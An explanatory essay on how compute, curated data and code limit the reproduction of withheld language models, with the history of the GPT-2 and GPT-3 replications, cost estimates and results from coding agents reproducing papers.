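# Training compute and curated data as the remaining barriers to reproducing withheld AI models

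## What it takes to rebuild a model that was not released

A machine learning model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a relatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, computers set the weights by running the model on many examples, comparing its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without training it, or train it further for their own purposes.

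AI researchers have routinely published weights alongside their papers so that colleagues can check the results and build on them. From 2019 onwards, some developers withheld the weights of particular models, and sometimes the code, data or method too. They feared misuse or wanted to sell access, and often both. Others can still build an equivalent by writing new code that implements a published method (reimplementation) and then training a new model that matches the original's performance (replication). A withheld model's protection period is the time from its announcement to the release of the first equivalent that anyone can download. Its length depends largely on what replication demands.

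### Code, data and compute

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives a crude formula for the ingredients of a trained model: code + data + compute. The dissertation draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

Part of the code defines the model's architecture, which is the sequence of calculations that combines an input with the weights. The rest reads the training examples, measures the model's error, corrects the weights and divides this work among many chips.

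Training data for a language model is mostly raw text, which a developer can collect from public web pages, so Shevlane treats data as a minor obstacle to rebuilding GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Curated data is harder to obtain because someone has to select, clean, label or write it.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

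Anyone can copy a published program or dataset for free, but compute has to be supplied again for each training run. An hour on a chip serves only one run, and the next team has to find an hour of its own. The finished weights are the exception, because they store the result of that computation in a file that anyone can duplicate. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that models are "basically like compressed compute".

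### How the code became cheap

To train a neural network, researchers once had to work out by hand how the error changes with each weight, then write software to do the calculations efficiently on a particular chip. TensorFlow and PyTorch, free libraries that began at Google and Facebook respectively, do both automatically once the researcher describes the architecture in a few hundred lines of code.

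GPT-3 does not fit into the memory of a single chip, so its developers had to spread both the model and the calculation over many machines. Companies have also given away the software for doing this. The chip maker NVIDIA published Megatron-LM in 2019, with code for splitting a language model across many of its processors, and Microsoft followed with a library called DeepSpeed. Shevlane attributes these releases to commercial motives, since free training software can bring customers to the hardware. NVIDIA sells the processors, Microsoft rents them out, and Google wanted researchers to write for its own competing chips. A graduate student who had helped to replicate GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high-school student could train such a model with Megatron's code and enough money.

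The methods had also become simpler. Shevlane compares GPT-3 with QANTA, a prize-winning 2014 system that answered quiz questions. QANTA relied partly on an algorithm that arranged the words of a sentence into a tree. Its five developers also curated the questions so that each answer in the test appeared at least six times in the training set. GPT-3 has no such tree algorithm and learns the relations between words from a dataset about 20,000 times larger. A competitor therefore has fewer techniques to rediscover but much more computation to pay for.

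Rebuilding a model could be difficult even when it was cheap. Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to rebuild GPT-3. He told Shevlane that GPT-2 had only required plugging the parts together, but that GPT-3 posed real engineering problems even with DeepSpeed available. He thought five to ten good engineers could solve them.

### What coding agents have added

Since then AI systems have begun to write the code themselves. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs on a computer and respond to the results. The agents had to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference, working from the papers alone and barred from looking at the original code. A language model graded their work against 8,316 small requirements that the papers' authors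 had helped to write. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work (counting the best of three attempts), compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

A side experiment in the same study tested code-writing more directly. o1 scored 43.4% when the markers judged only whether the program seemed right, without running it, and 24.4% with the same set-up and the full marking scheme. In early 2025, writing plausible code was already easier than getting the published result from it.

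Evidence from 2026 is richer, though it leaves out the strongest systems. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released, then had four agents try to reproduce one central number from each. Where code, data and weights were all public, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. The best rate was 27% where the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15% where the code was missing. Comparing these categories gives a small-scale test of how withholding affects reproduction, though papers without code may also differ from the others in other ways.

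The pattern suggests that code still matters. Missing weights made little difference. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, dropped from 41% to 27%, which was within the range of chance, and the other three did about as well without the weights as with them. Missing code made a large difference to DeepSeek's agent, and all four agents did worst without it. The agents had enough computing time but lacked care and judgement. They used 1,888 of the 10,208 hours the researchers had granted them on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the most demanding papers, they used 6.2% of their allowance and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.

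Two things qualify the conclusion. First, the runs were cheap. They cost $12.21 on average, chips included, and agents without the authors' code succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts, so each success cost about $124 at the average price. That is still cheap for a method that fails nine times out of ten, provided somebody can recognise a success, which a paper's published results make possible. Second, Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and three of the four models they tested have weights that anyone may download. Scores in this field also go out of date fast. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, a test built from machine learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

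A much larger and looser exercise took place in the summer of 2026, when the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv invited the public to reproduce papers from the ICML conference with coding agents. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge accepted 266 of them, about 12%, as fully reproduced, and found at least one verified claim in 51%. Effort varied between attempts, and funding was small. Hugging Face promised $20 of chip time to each of the first 750 people who asked, according to its *Reproducing ICML 2026*. The 12% is therefore a poor guide to what a determined team could do, but the exercise does show how much published work amateurs with agents could check in under three weeks.

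None of this reaches the scale at which developers usually withhold models. Salunkhe and colleagues capped each experiment at 96 H100-hours, or $192 at the rate they used. Training GPT-3 on one of NVIDIA's older A100 chips would take about 560,000 hours, even if the chip ran at half its theoretical speed throughout. Tests of small experiments can establish what code costs, but they provide almost no evidence about whether compute prevents anyone from rebuilding a withheld model.

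### The case for withholding weights, as an argument

With code this cheap, the case for holding back weights runs as follows.

1. Anyone who has a published description of a method can get working code for it at little cost.
2. Nearly all the cost of an equivalent model therefore lies in training compute, and in whatever data someone has to assemble or curate.
3. People without the weights have no cheaper way to an equivalent model than to pay that cost.
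4. So withholding the weights protects the public in proportion to the cost: hardly at all where training is cheap, and for a good while where only a few organisations can afford it.

If this is right, withholding small results achieves little unless their data are hard to assemble, while withholding the most expensive models achieves a lot. Shevlane says a "compute moat" exists where a class of AI systems takes more computation to train than most actors can afford or obtain. The few developers who can train such systems are then better placed to govern them. There are fewer parties to coordinate or regulate, and each developer can decide which capabilities to offer and for what uses, because nobody can download a substitute. Shevlane offers this as an interpretation of how OpenAI handled GPT-3, which customers could use only through the company's servers. He does not claim that everyone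 at OpenAI saw it that way, and the arrangement may have begun as a business plan.

An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron described the moat around GPT-3 as "tiny" and expected it to last a year at most. Another, Robin, worried that freely downloadable rivals would arrive and undercut OpenAI's bans on malicious uses, but expected the moat to widen later. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars, and a team could still get that much computing time as a favour from a cloud company, but not if experiments came to cost billions.

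The argument has other weak points besides the cost. The agents' failures showed that having working code is not the same as being able to use it well, and a published method may leave out what its authors learned by trial and error. The need for this skill could make a protection period longer than the price of compute suggests. Failed runs could also lengthen it, because a large training run may break down or produce a disappointing model, and the team still has to pay for the compute it used.

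Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, also shortens the protection. If a developer sells access to a withheld model, a second developer can distill it for the price of the queries. This can spare the second developer much of the work of curating data and discovering what good output looks like, which weakens the claim that there is no cheaper way to rebuild the model than paying for everything again.

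Releases by other developers may be the most serious difficulty. Once one team replicates a model and publishes its weights, everyone else gets them free, including people who could never have paid for the training. How long the barrier lasts therefore depends less on what a typical wrongdoer can afford than on whether anyone with enough money, or a generous enough sponsor, wants to publish. Shevlane recognises this. His strategy does not require a monopoly, but it does require every developer with a comparable model to guard it in a comparable way. Two start-ups, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, did roughly that with their own GPT-3-like models, whereas EleutherAI intended to release its model openly.

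### The price of inexperience

How much do skill and failed runs add to the bill? Ben Cottier, a researcher who traced how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to the next, wrote down a simple formula that allows an estimate:

total cost = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the training compute of the final, successful run, and P is the list price for renting a unit of compute. K is a multiplier that adds the cost of preliminary experiments, tests and failures to that of the final run. If K = 2, the team spends as much on these as on the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays after any discount. U is the hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the team achieves. Chips are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or from other chips, and a team that reaches only a third of top speed must rent them for three times as long as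 it would at full speed.

For GPT-3, Q is 3.14 × 10⁸ petaFLOP (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). Cottier took P from Google's 2022 price for the A100, about $0.0026 per petaFLOP, or roughly $2.90 for an hour at full speed. Multiplying the two gives $0.82 million, the cost of the final run for a team that paid the list price, wasted no chip time and needed no trial runs. The other three terms correct for these assumptions, which no real team meets.

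| Team | K | D | U | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own hardware | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | about $1.0 million |
| Start-up with experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | about $2.9 million |
| Less experienced team, renting | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | about $8.6 million |

The D of 0.30 rests on Cottier's assumption that owning chips saves 70% of the rental price. The 0.63 reflects the 37% discount Google Cloud gave customers who committed for a year. He pictured the least experienced team as four people with a combined two years of full-time work on billion-parameter models.

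The same model on the same chips thus costs one team nearly nine times as much as another. Slightly more than a factor of two comes from the discount, which has as much to do with capital as with competence, although Cottier argues that the two go together because the best engineers tend to work where the data centres are. If the inexperienced team had the laboratory's hardware at the laboratory's price, its bill would fall to $4.1 million. The remaining gap of a little over fourfold comes from extra trial runs and idle chips.

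Under this formula, skill and money are partly interchangeable. An inexperienced team can still replicate GPT-3 but has to buy more chip time, so a well-funded beginner can succeed where an expert without enough money cannot. There must be a level of skill below which no budget is enough, but the formula does not identify it. Cottier acknowledges that the formula is crude, since utilisation does not really rise linearly with experience. He put 70% confidence in the rough picture, with the budgets uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

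Free software can reduce the part of the cost that depends on skill. Libraries such as Megatron-LM raise U for everyone who uses them, and published accounts of what went wrong in earlier runs should lower K. EleutherAI's volunteers reached a utilisation of about 0.38 on a model that took roughly a third of GPT-3's compute, and spent only half as much on preliminary work as on the final run, which makes their K 1.5. They had practised on smaller models for a year, and one of the leading contributors thought they had also been lucky. Even so, an unpaid group had come closer to the laboratory's row of the table than to the beginners'. Q and P can also change. In March 2022 DeepMind published new rules for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on, and Cottier calculates that these cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third.

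The formula leaves out data, wages and calendar time. Omitting data matters little for GPT-3, which learned mostly from text on the open web. But the estimate could be badly wrong for a model that depends on measurements only one laboratory has made, or on answers that experts had to write, and compute would then be a smaller obstacle than data.

The team that trains a model may not be the one that pays for it. Cottier judged that four people with modest experience could not get a budget of around $10 million unless they worked inside a company's AI laboratory or found a sponsor, perhaps a state agency. Donated compute, which is computing time that a cloud company, chip maker or state provides free, can reduce the team's own bill to zero without reducing the number of chips the run uses.

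## The replication of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given a few lines, the model could continue coherently for a page or more, though it often took several attempts to get a good result.

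OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abusive posts and spam in bulk. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences.

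Cameron, the OpenAI employee who later called GPT-3's moat "tiny", told Shevlane that the decision was also partly symbolic. He expected AI to advance quickly and wanted researchers to get used to holding models back before doing so became important. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model, and Cameron and his colleagues wanted to frame the debate before somebody released one in the normal way.

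In May OpenAI began to call its policy "staged release" and published a version with 345 million parameters, reasoning that many others could already train something as good. A version with 774 million parameters followed on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. In the meantime OpenAI named four university groups that could study the larger versions under a licence that forbade them to share the weights. Most other researchers had to wait for the public releases.

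The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of a replication in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). GPT-2's predecessor had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs). GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 GPUs for a month. Renting them as ten servers at $7.34 an hour each would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Alternatively, a team could buy a machine with eight GPUs for about $20,000 and train the model over ten months. He thought a successful replication was at least a couple of months away.

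### Leahy's attempt

Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, was then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He had never used a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, or a TPU, a chip Google designs for its data centres. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that he worked on the project for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money assembling the data and testing the code. Google supplied the remaining computing time through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which was free for researchers. For the main run, he had a cluster of TPUs for about a week, and he believed it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He told Shevlane that the donated time was worth around $43,000.

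On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a smaller model, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version and therefore the largest GPT-2 model that anyone could download at the time.

The big model turned out to be much worse than he had thought. Researchers commonly score language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely ones. Leahy had let training and test data mix, among other mistakes, so his first scores were unreliable. Leahy's *Addendum* gives corrected figures, which he worked out with OpenAI's help:

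| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of story passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the 117-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released in February. Yet it had the same number of parameters as OpenAI's full-size model, and he had used at least as much hardware. His model fell short because OpenAI's paper had left out details, such as how the learning rate changed during training, and because he had made his own substitutions. He had collected his own web pages and used a different algorithm for adjusting the weights, since the usual one needed more memory than his chips had. Rowan Zellers, a University of Washington researcher who was building a similar model, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly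 everything right but had used too little data. Leahy believed that the faults were easy to fix. His failure is still some evidence that free compute and a published method were not quite enough, at least for a beginner's first attempt.

### Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

Zellers and his colleagues at the university and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, started work on their own model, Grover, in April and announced it in late May. Grover resembled GPT-2, but they had trained it on news articles so that it would write fake ones. They wanted to find out what a propagandist could do and how to detect the fake articles. A user could specify a headline and a web address, and Grover would write an article to match. People in the team's tests rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers.

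The team withheld the weights of the largest Grover model but published the training code, the smaller models, and its detectors for machine-written news. It shared the largest model's weights with researchers who asked by email. Shevlane considered this very insecure because Zellers checked applicants mainly by searching for their names on Google. In September the team published everything, arguing that other large models were by then available.

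Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, adapted Grover's training code to GPT-2's task and kept its training settings largely unchanged. For the data, they followed OpenAI's brief description of its own collection, which consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. They extracted the text, kept only English, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI had not explained its cleaning rules in detail, and the students got no reply when they wrote to ask about the model. On 22 August they published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenGPT-2. Its perplexity was generally a little worse than the full GPT-2's but better than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released two days earlier.

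The students had no previous experience with language models, yet they succeeded where Leahy had failed, using the same kind of chips from the same sponsor. They most likely succeeded because they started from training code that already worked. They also published their dataset, OpenWebText, which stayed in use much longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

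Estimates of OpenGPT-2's cost vary widely. Google's donation was worth about $500,000, because the students trained ten models, varying the dataset and other choices. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the price of a single training run at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone could reproduce the model for under $10,000 by using slower, cheaper hardware, waiting more than a month and skipping the experiments. The students' ten runs make K 10 in Cottier's formula, twice what he assumed for an inexperienced team. The first model was the best, so the other nine runs, some $450,000 of computing time, brought no improvement, though the students could not have known that beforehand. Anyone who copied their recipe afterwards could skip the search and faced a barrier of somewhere between $10,000 and $50,000.

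Their announcement at first quoted the $500,000, but they removed the figure after a reader asked who had that much money lying around, because they thought it was misleading. The price of a single run is close to Howard's forecast and to a later estimate of the cost of OpenAI's own run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He calculated that 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 per TPU-hour cost about $43,000, and Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he matched that run's result for about $73 in January 2026.

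In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users choose the kind of text they wanted, such as posts in the style of a conspiracy forum. This made it easier to steer than GPT-2, which many had argued was too hard to control to be of much use to a propagandist. The licence was permissive. Salesforce asked users not to use the model for purposes such as violence, hate or environmental destruction, but conceded that the request had no legal force. Its researchers had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, but not with OpenAI's policy team. They wrote that self-regulation by researchers could not adequately address misuse, and that people working on defences needed the model.

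### Why Google gave the compute away

Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained on Google's cloud. Leahy had nearly given up because his first allocation of TPUs had too little memory for the full model. When the programme's staff asked for feedback on the hardware, he mentioned what he was trying to build, and they offered him a much larger machine. He thought they did so because someone on the team found the project funny.

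Gokaslan had a more commercial explanation. Developers must tailor the code for training a large model to a particular kind of chip, so anyone building on a model trained with TPUs will find it easiest to keep using TPUs, which companies have to rent from Google. For part of 2019 it was also much easier to train a model of GPT-2's size on TPUs than on GPUs, and a series of published replications advertised that advantage well. This is a recipient's account, not Google's, but it fits with a request from the head of the programme. He asked the students to release their model quietly because, after the attention Leahy had attracted, he did not want the press to write that Google was handing out dangerous computing power.

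NVIDIA, which makes most of the competing GPUs, responded in August with a GPT-2-like model of 8.3 billion parameters. It published the Megatron code, which could attract customers for its chips, but withheld the weights. Releasing the weights would have done less for chip sales, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. Cameron told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld them to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings.

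The price of compute was thus a weaker barrier than it seemed, because two of the largest suppliers stood to gain when outsiders trained large language models, and one of them was willing to cover the cost. But that supplier chose whom to fund. The students applied unsuccessfully through the programme's website, and got their allocation only after finding someone at Brown who knew the programme's head.

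### How long the withholding worked

Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor could first have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 four to seven months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenGPT-2, the first such model available for public download, appeared just over six months after the announcement. The low end of the estimate makes sense if one counts Grover, because an impostor could probably have obtained the weights of its largest version by email from late May. By September, CTRL and Grover were both freely available, so withholding GPT-2 offered little protection. Cameron admitted that the spread of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

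Compute accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August, mentions conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though OpenAI knew of no public release of a full-size model at the time. These groups had covered the cost of training but did not release their weights. Hugging Face had trained its own GPT-2 and promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news, but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters for a study of machine-written text and did not publish it either. If everyone had published immediately, as is usual in the field, the protection period would probably have been shorter, perhaps not much longer than the two months Howard had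 given as a minimum.

Shevlane points out that companies were better placed than universities to withhold models. Companies review papers before publication, employ policy and public relations staff, and can order a researcher to keep a model private. A university has little such power over two graduate students with a cluster of borrowed TPUs. Salesforce was an exception among companies, because it had all these controls and published anyway.

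It is hard to say whether the six months prevented any harm. MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use of the versions it had already released. In November the company again found that the disinformation it feared had not materialised. Propagandists may have had no use for such models yet, or they may have wanted a better one than they could get. The absence of misuse of the smaller versions does not show which explanation is right, because those versions wrote less coherently than the model OpenAI was worried about.

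### The critics and the argument from norms

Many researchers thought the barrier was too low to justify withholding the model. Howard, who was undecided on whether OpenAI should release it, objected that the barrier would also stop the wrong people. A government that wanted to sway an election could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations and volunteers who might build defences could not. EFF, the American digital rights group, likewise noted that powerful actors could recreate the risks on OpenAI's list. It criticised the company for publishing no rigorous risk assessment and for showing the model to journalists but not to independent researchers. Gokaslan concluded from his own project that GPT-2 was a poor candidate for staged release because too many people could afford to train it. AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, lists the Brown replication as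 proof that a bad actor with enough skill and compute could have done the same.

Google gave the students $500,000 of computing time, which it would hardly have given a spammer. A single training run cost $10,000 to $50,000, which a casual troublemaker could not afford but a serious criminal business or any state could. Withholding GPT-2's weights therefore did keep some people from obtaining such a model until August, but they were the people least able to produce the large-scale disinformation that OpenAI had warned about.

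Zellers made a different objection, that secrecy weakened the defence. His team had found Grover useful for recognising its own output, and he told Shevlane that the greatest danger was leaving researchers without models to study before adversaries built better ones. He thought the published detectors were good enough for the time being. OpenAI was less confident in its August report. Its own detectors were about 90–95% accurate, while a system in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

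The best reply to the critics concerned how the field treats cautious developers, and it held whatever the price of a replication. In the week after his announcement, Leahy talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2. They told him more about how governments and propagandists might use it. He came away less sure of his position but still inclined to publish. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that a release would do little direct harm, since GPT-2 only produced babble and far more powerful systems were to come. He was more concerned with how the field would treat the developers of those systems. If researchers mocked or undercut anyone who paused to check a model's safety, he argued,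 each laboratory would feel pressure to release first and check later. He saw GPT-2 as a chance for the field to practise waiting while mistakes would still do little harm.

This changed Leahy's mind at once. On 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he announced that he would keep the weights private and wrote that the community should respect safety concerns even when they later prove wrong. He did not want to become the well-known first case of someone breaking the norm. When members of the forum LessWrong discussed the essay, some called the gesture purely symbolic because the model was so poor, and Leahy agreed. His one practical reason for caution was that someone could have trained a better model from his weights with less compute than starting from scratch would take.

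The argument still holds if anyone with $50,000 could rebuild GPT-2, because a norm can become established even when the first model withheld under it is harmless. It gained some support in early 2020, when Microsoft withheld the weights of a language model with 17 billion parameters, a decision Cameron attributed to the concerns OpenAI had raised about text generation. But a norm works only if nearly everyone who can afford to train the model accepts it, and the Brown students show how easily someone can be missed. They had written to the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no reply, and nobody from OpenAI's policy team made the argument to them that Shlegeris had made to Leahy.

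Practising on a weak model also damaged OpenAI's credibility. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype about work that other groups were also doing, and Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, remarked that withholding the model made it look more impressive than it was. Shevlane thinks this reaction is hard to avoid, because calling a model newly dangerous also means claiming credit for a breakthrough. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared the episode to a trader being right about where a market is heading but losing money by getting the timing wrong. Leahy's own EleutherAI later argued in *Why release a large language model* that keeping this technology from bad actors was futile.

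## The open replications of GPT-3 and who paid for them

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper gave the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training starts). OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the full dataset, and this time released no smaller versions either.

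Anyone who wanted to use GPT-3 had to send text to OpenAI's servers. As Shevlane describes, the company's rules banned applications that posted on social media, dealt with politics or worked in sensitive settings such as psychiatry. Developers needed approval before launching a product. OpenAI's staff sometimes tested the products, and the company built software to detect political text in case someone used GPT-3 for election propaganda. Anyone who had the weights of an equally good model could avoid these controls.

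When OpenAI launched in 2015, by contrast, two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, said they wanted AI to be freely available to everyone. When an interviewer asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and that their many AIs would hold back the occasional bad actor. Shevlane does not know why the company changed course, but suggests that staff turnover and worries about surveillance in China may have contributed.

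### EleutherAI's search for chips

Connor Leahy had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, but he wanted the public to have GPT-3. He told Shevlane that later versions could be very risky, and that researchers without large budgets needed a model of this kind to find out how it worked.

EleutherAI, his volunteer collective, assembled its own training text, a dataset called the Pile, without any funding, and published it in 2020. Removing the duplicates alone took several days. Cottier, whose cost formula appeared earlier, guesses that the lack of a ready-made dataset held up EleutherAI's largest model by about four weeks, with a 90% interval of one to ten weeks. (He gives such intervals for most of his estimates. He thinks it 90% likely that the true value lies inside.)

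Chips were much harder to get. EleutherAI began with TPUs from the Google programme that had supplied the GPT-2 replications. It used them to train GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, which it released in the summer of 2021. Leahy said Google could not spare enough TPUs for long enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. By December 2020 the team was ready to give up on the full-size model.

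In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI, criticised Google's donations in his newsletter. He wrote that Google published principles for responsible AI yet was helping others release models that raised real ethical problems, through a process that "lets it sidestep accountability". He asked whether the programme had become a way for Google to help create open models without having to say it had chosen to release them. An EleutherAI member replied on Twitter that the head of the programme knew exactly what the group was doing. The member said the group had discussed its work with him several times, mostly to ask for enough uninterrupted TPU time to reach 100 billion parameters, which it had not received.

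The reply supports part of Clark's complaint, since somebody at Google knew what the chips were for. It also suggests that Google's help stopped at a few billion parameters because the company lacked spare capacity. Neither account indicates that Google objected to a public GPT-3.

The project survived because of CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company that owned many GPUs and was moving into cloud computing. CoreWeave planned to buy more NVIDIA GPUs and rent them to people training large models, but it had no machine learning engineers to work out what those customers would need. EleutherAI offered to test the hardware and advise the company. In return, CoreWeave would buy the GPUs and let the group train its model on them and release it for free.

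CoreWeave, the new sponsor, could not get enough chips either. When Shevlane interviewed Leahy in April 2021, the company had ordered hundreds of GPUs, but they had not arrived because of the worldwide chip shortage. For a time, then, the barrier to replicating GPT-3 was the wait for chips, which more money might not have shortened by much.

When EleutherAI changed sponsors, it also had to change hardware and rewrite its training code. It combined NVIDIA's Megatron software with Microsoft's DeepSpeed and developed the result for more than a year, though most contributors worked on it far less than full time. Cottier thinks the group would have finished about two months sooner (with a range of one to six) if OpenAI had published its code. The group took its hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper because it lacked the resources to test alternatives, and he guesses that this saved about two weeks.

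EleutherAI finished training GPT-NeoX-20B on 25 January 2022 and released it in February. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and performed worse than GPT-3. Cottier estimates its training compute at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 30% of GPT-3's. According to Sid Black, who did most of the work, the group spent none of its own money on compute. Shevlane considers the episode a win for NVIDIA, which received CoreWeave's order and gained another published example of how to train a large model on its chips.

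### Meta's copy and the French state's computer

Meta's OPT-175B was the first model built to replicate GPT-3 at full size whose weights outsiders could obtain. Eleven people built it in 78 days, including 33 days of training. They too used Megatron, and their training text included part of the Pile, so EleutherAI's unpaid work on data helped one of the world's richest companies. Meta announced the model in May 2022. Researchers could get the largest version only by applying, and the application form asked for at least one relevant publication. Cottier estimates that about 1,000 people (range 200 to 3,000) were eligible.

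BLOOM followed in July, and anyone could download it. It came from BigScience, an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face had started with GENCI, the French public body that funds scientific computing, and IDRIS, a French national computing centre. French research agencies granted time on the state's Jean Zay supercomputer worth an estimated €3 million (about $3.4 million). A few dozen people from companies and universities worked on the model's design, and about three engineers got it to train. Hugging Face, which had raised $40 million in 2021, supplied much of the labour. In 2019 it had promised not to publish a larger version of GPT-2 before OpenAI did.

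A third open project, GLM-130B, came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhipu.AI, a Chinese start-up, agreed on 26 April 2022 to sponsor the computing, and by 6 May the university's team was training the model on 96 servers with eight A100 chips each. The developers announced in August that the weights were public, but in October people still had to fill in an application form to get them.

Several companies had built comparable models before any of these and kept them private or sold access.

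| Model | Date | Who paid for the compute | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | trained December 2020, announced December 2021 | DeepMind | none |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver, South Korea) | May 2021 | Naver | none |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | AI21 Labs | none; paid use through a server |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | Meta | researchers, on application |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | French research agencies | anyone |
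| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University) | August 2022 | Zhipu.AI | on application in October 2022 |

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's study of nine models for Rethink Priorities, estimates that GPT-3 was withheld for 23 months, from the GPT-3 paper to OPT-175B. But only published researchers can request OPT-175B, and a protection period as defined earlier runs until anyone can download an equivalent. BLOOM is a better candidate for the end of that period, at about 26 months, though it was similar to GPT-3 but not a copy.

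Even these figures may be too low. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it used the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. After publishing the study, he told a reader that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a success. He was also 90% confident that in mid-November 2022, almost thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. The estimate of about two years is therefore fair if rough equivalence is enough, but otherwise too low.

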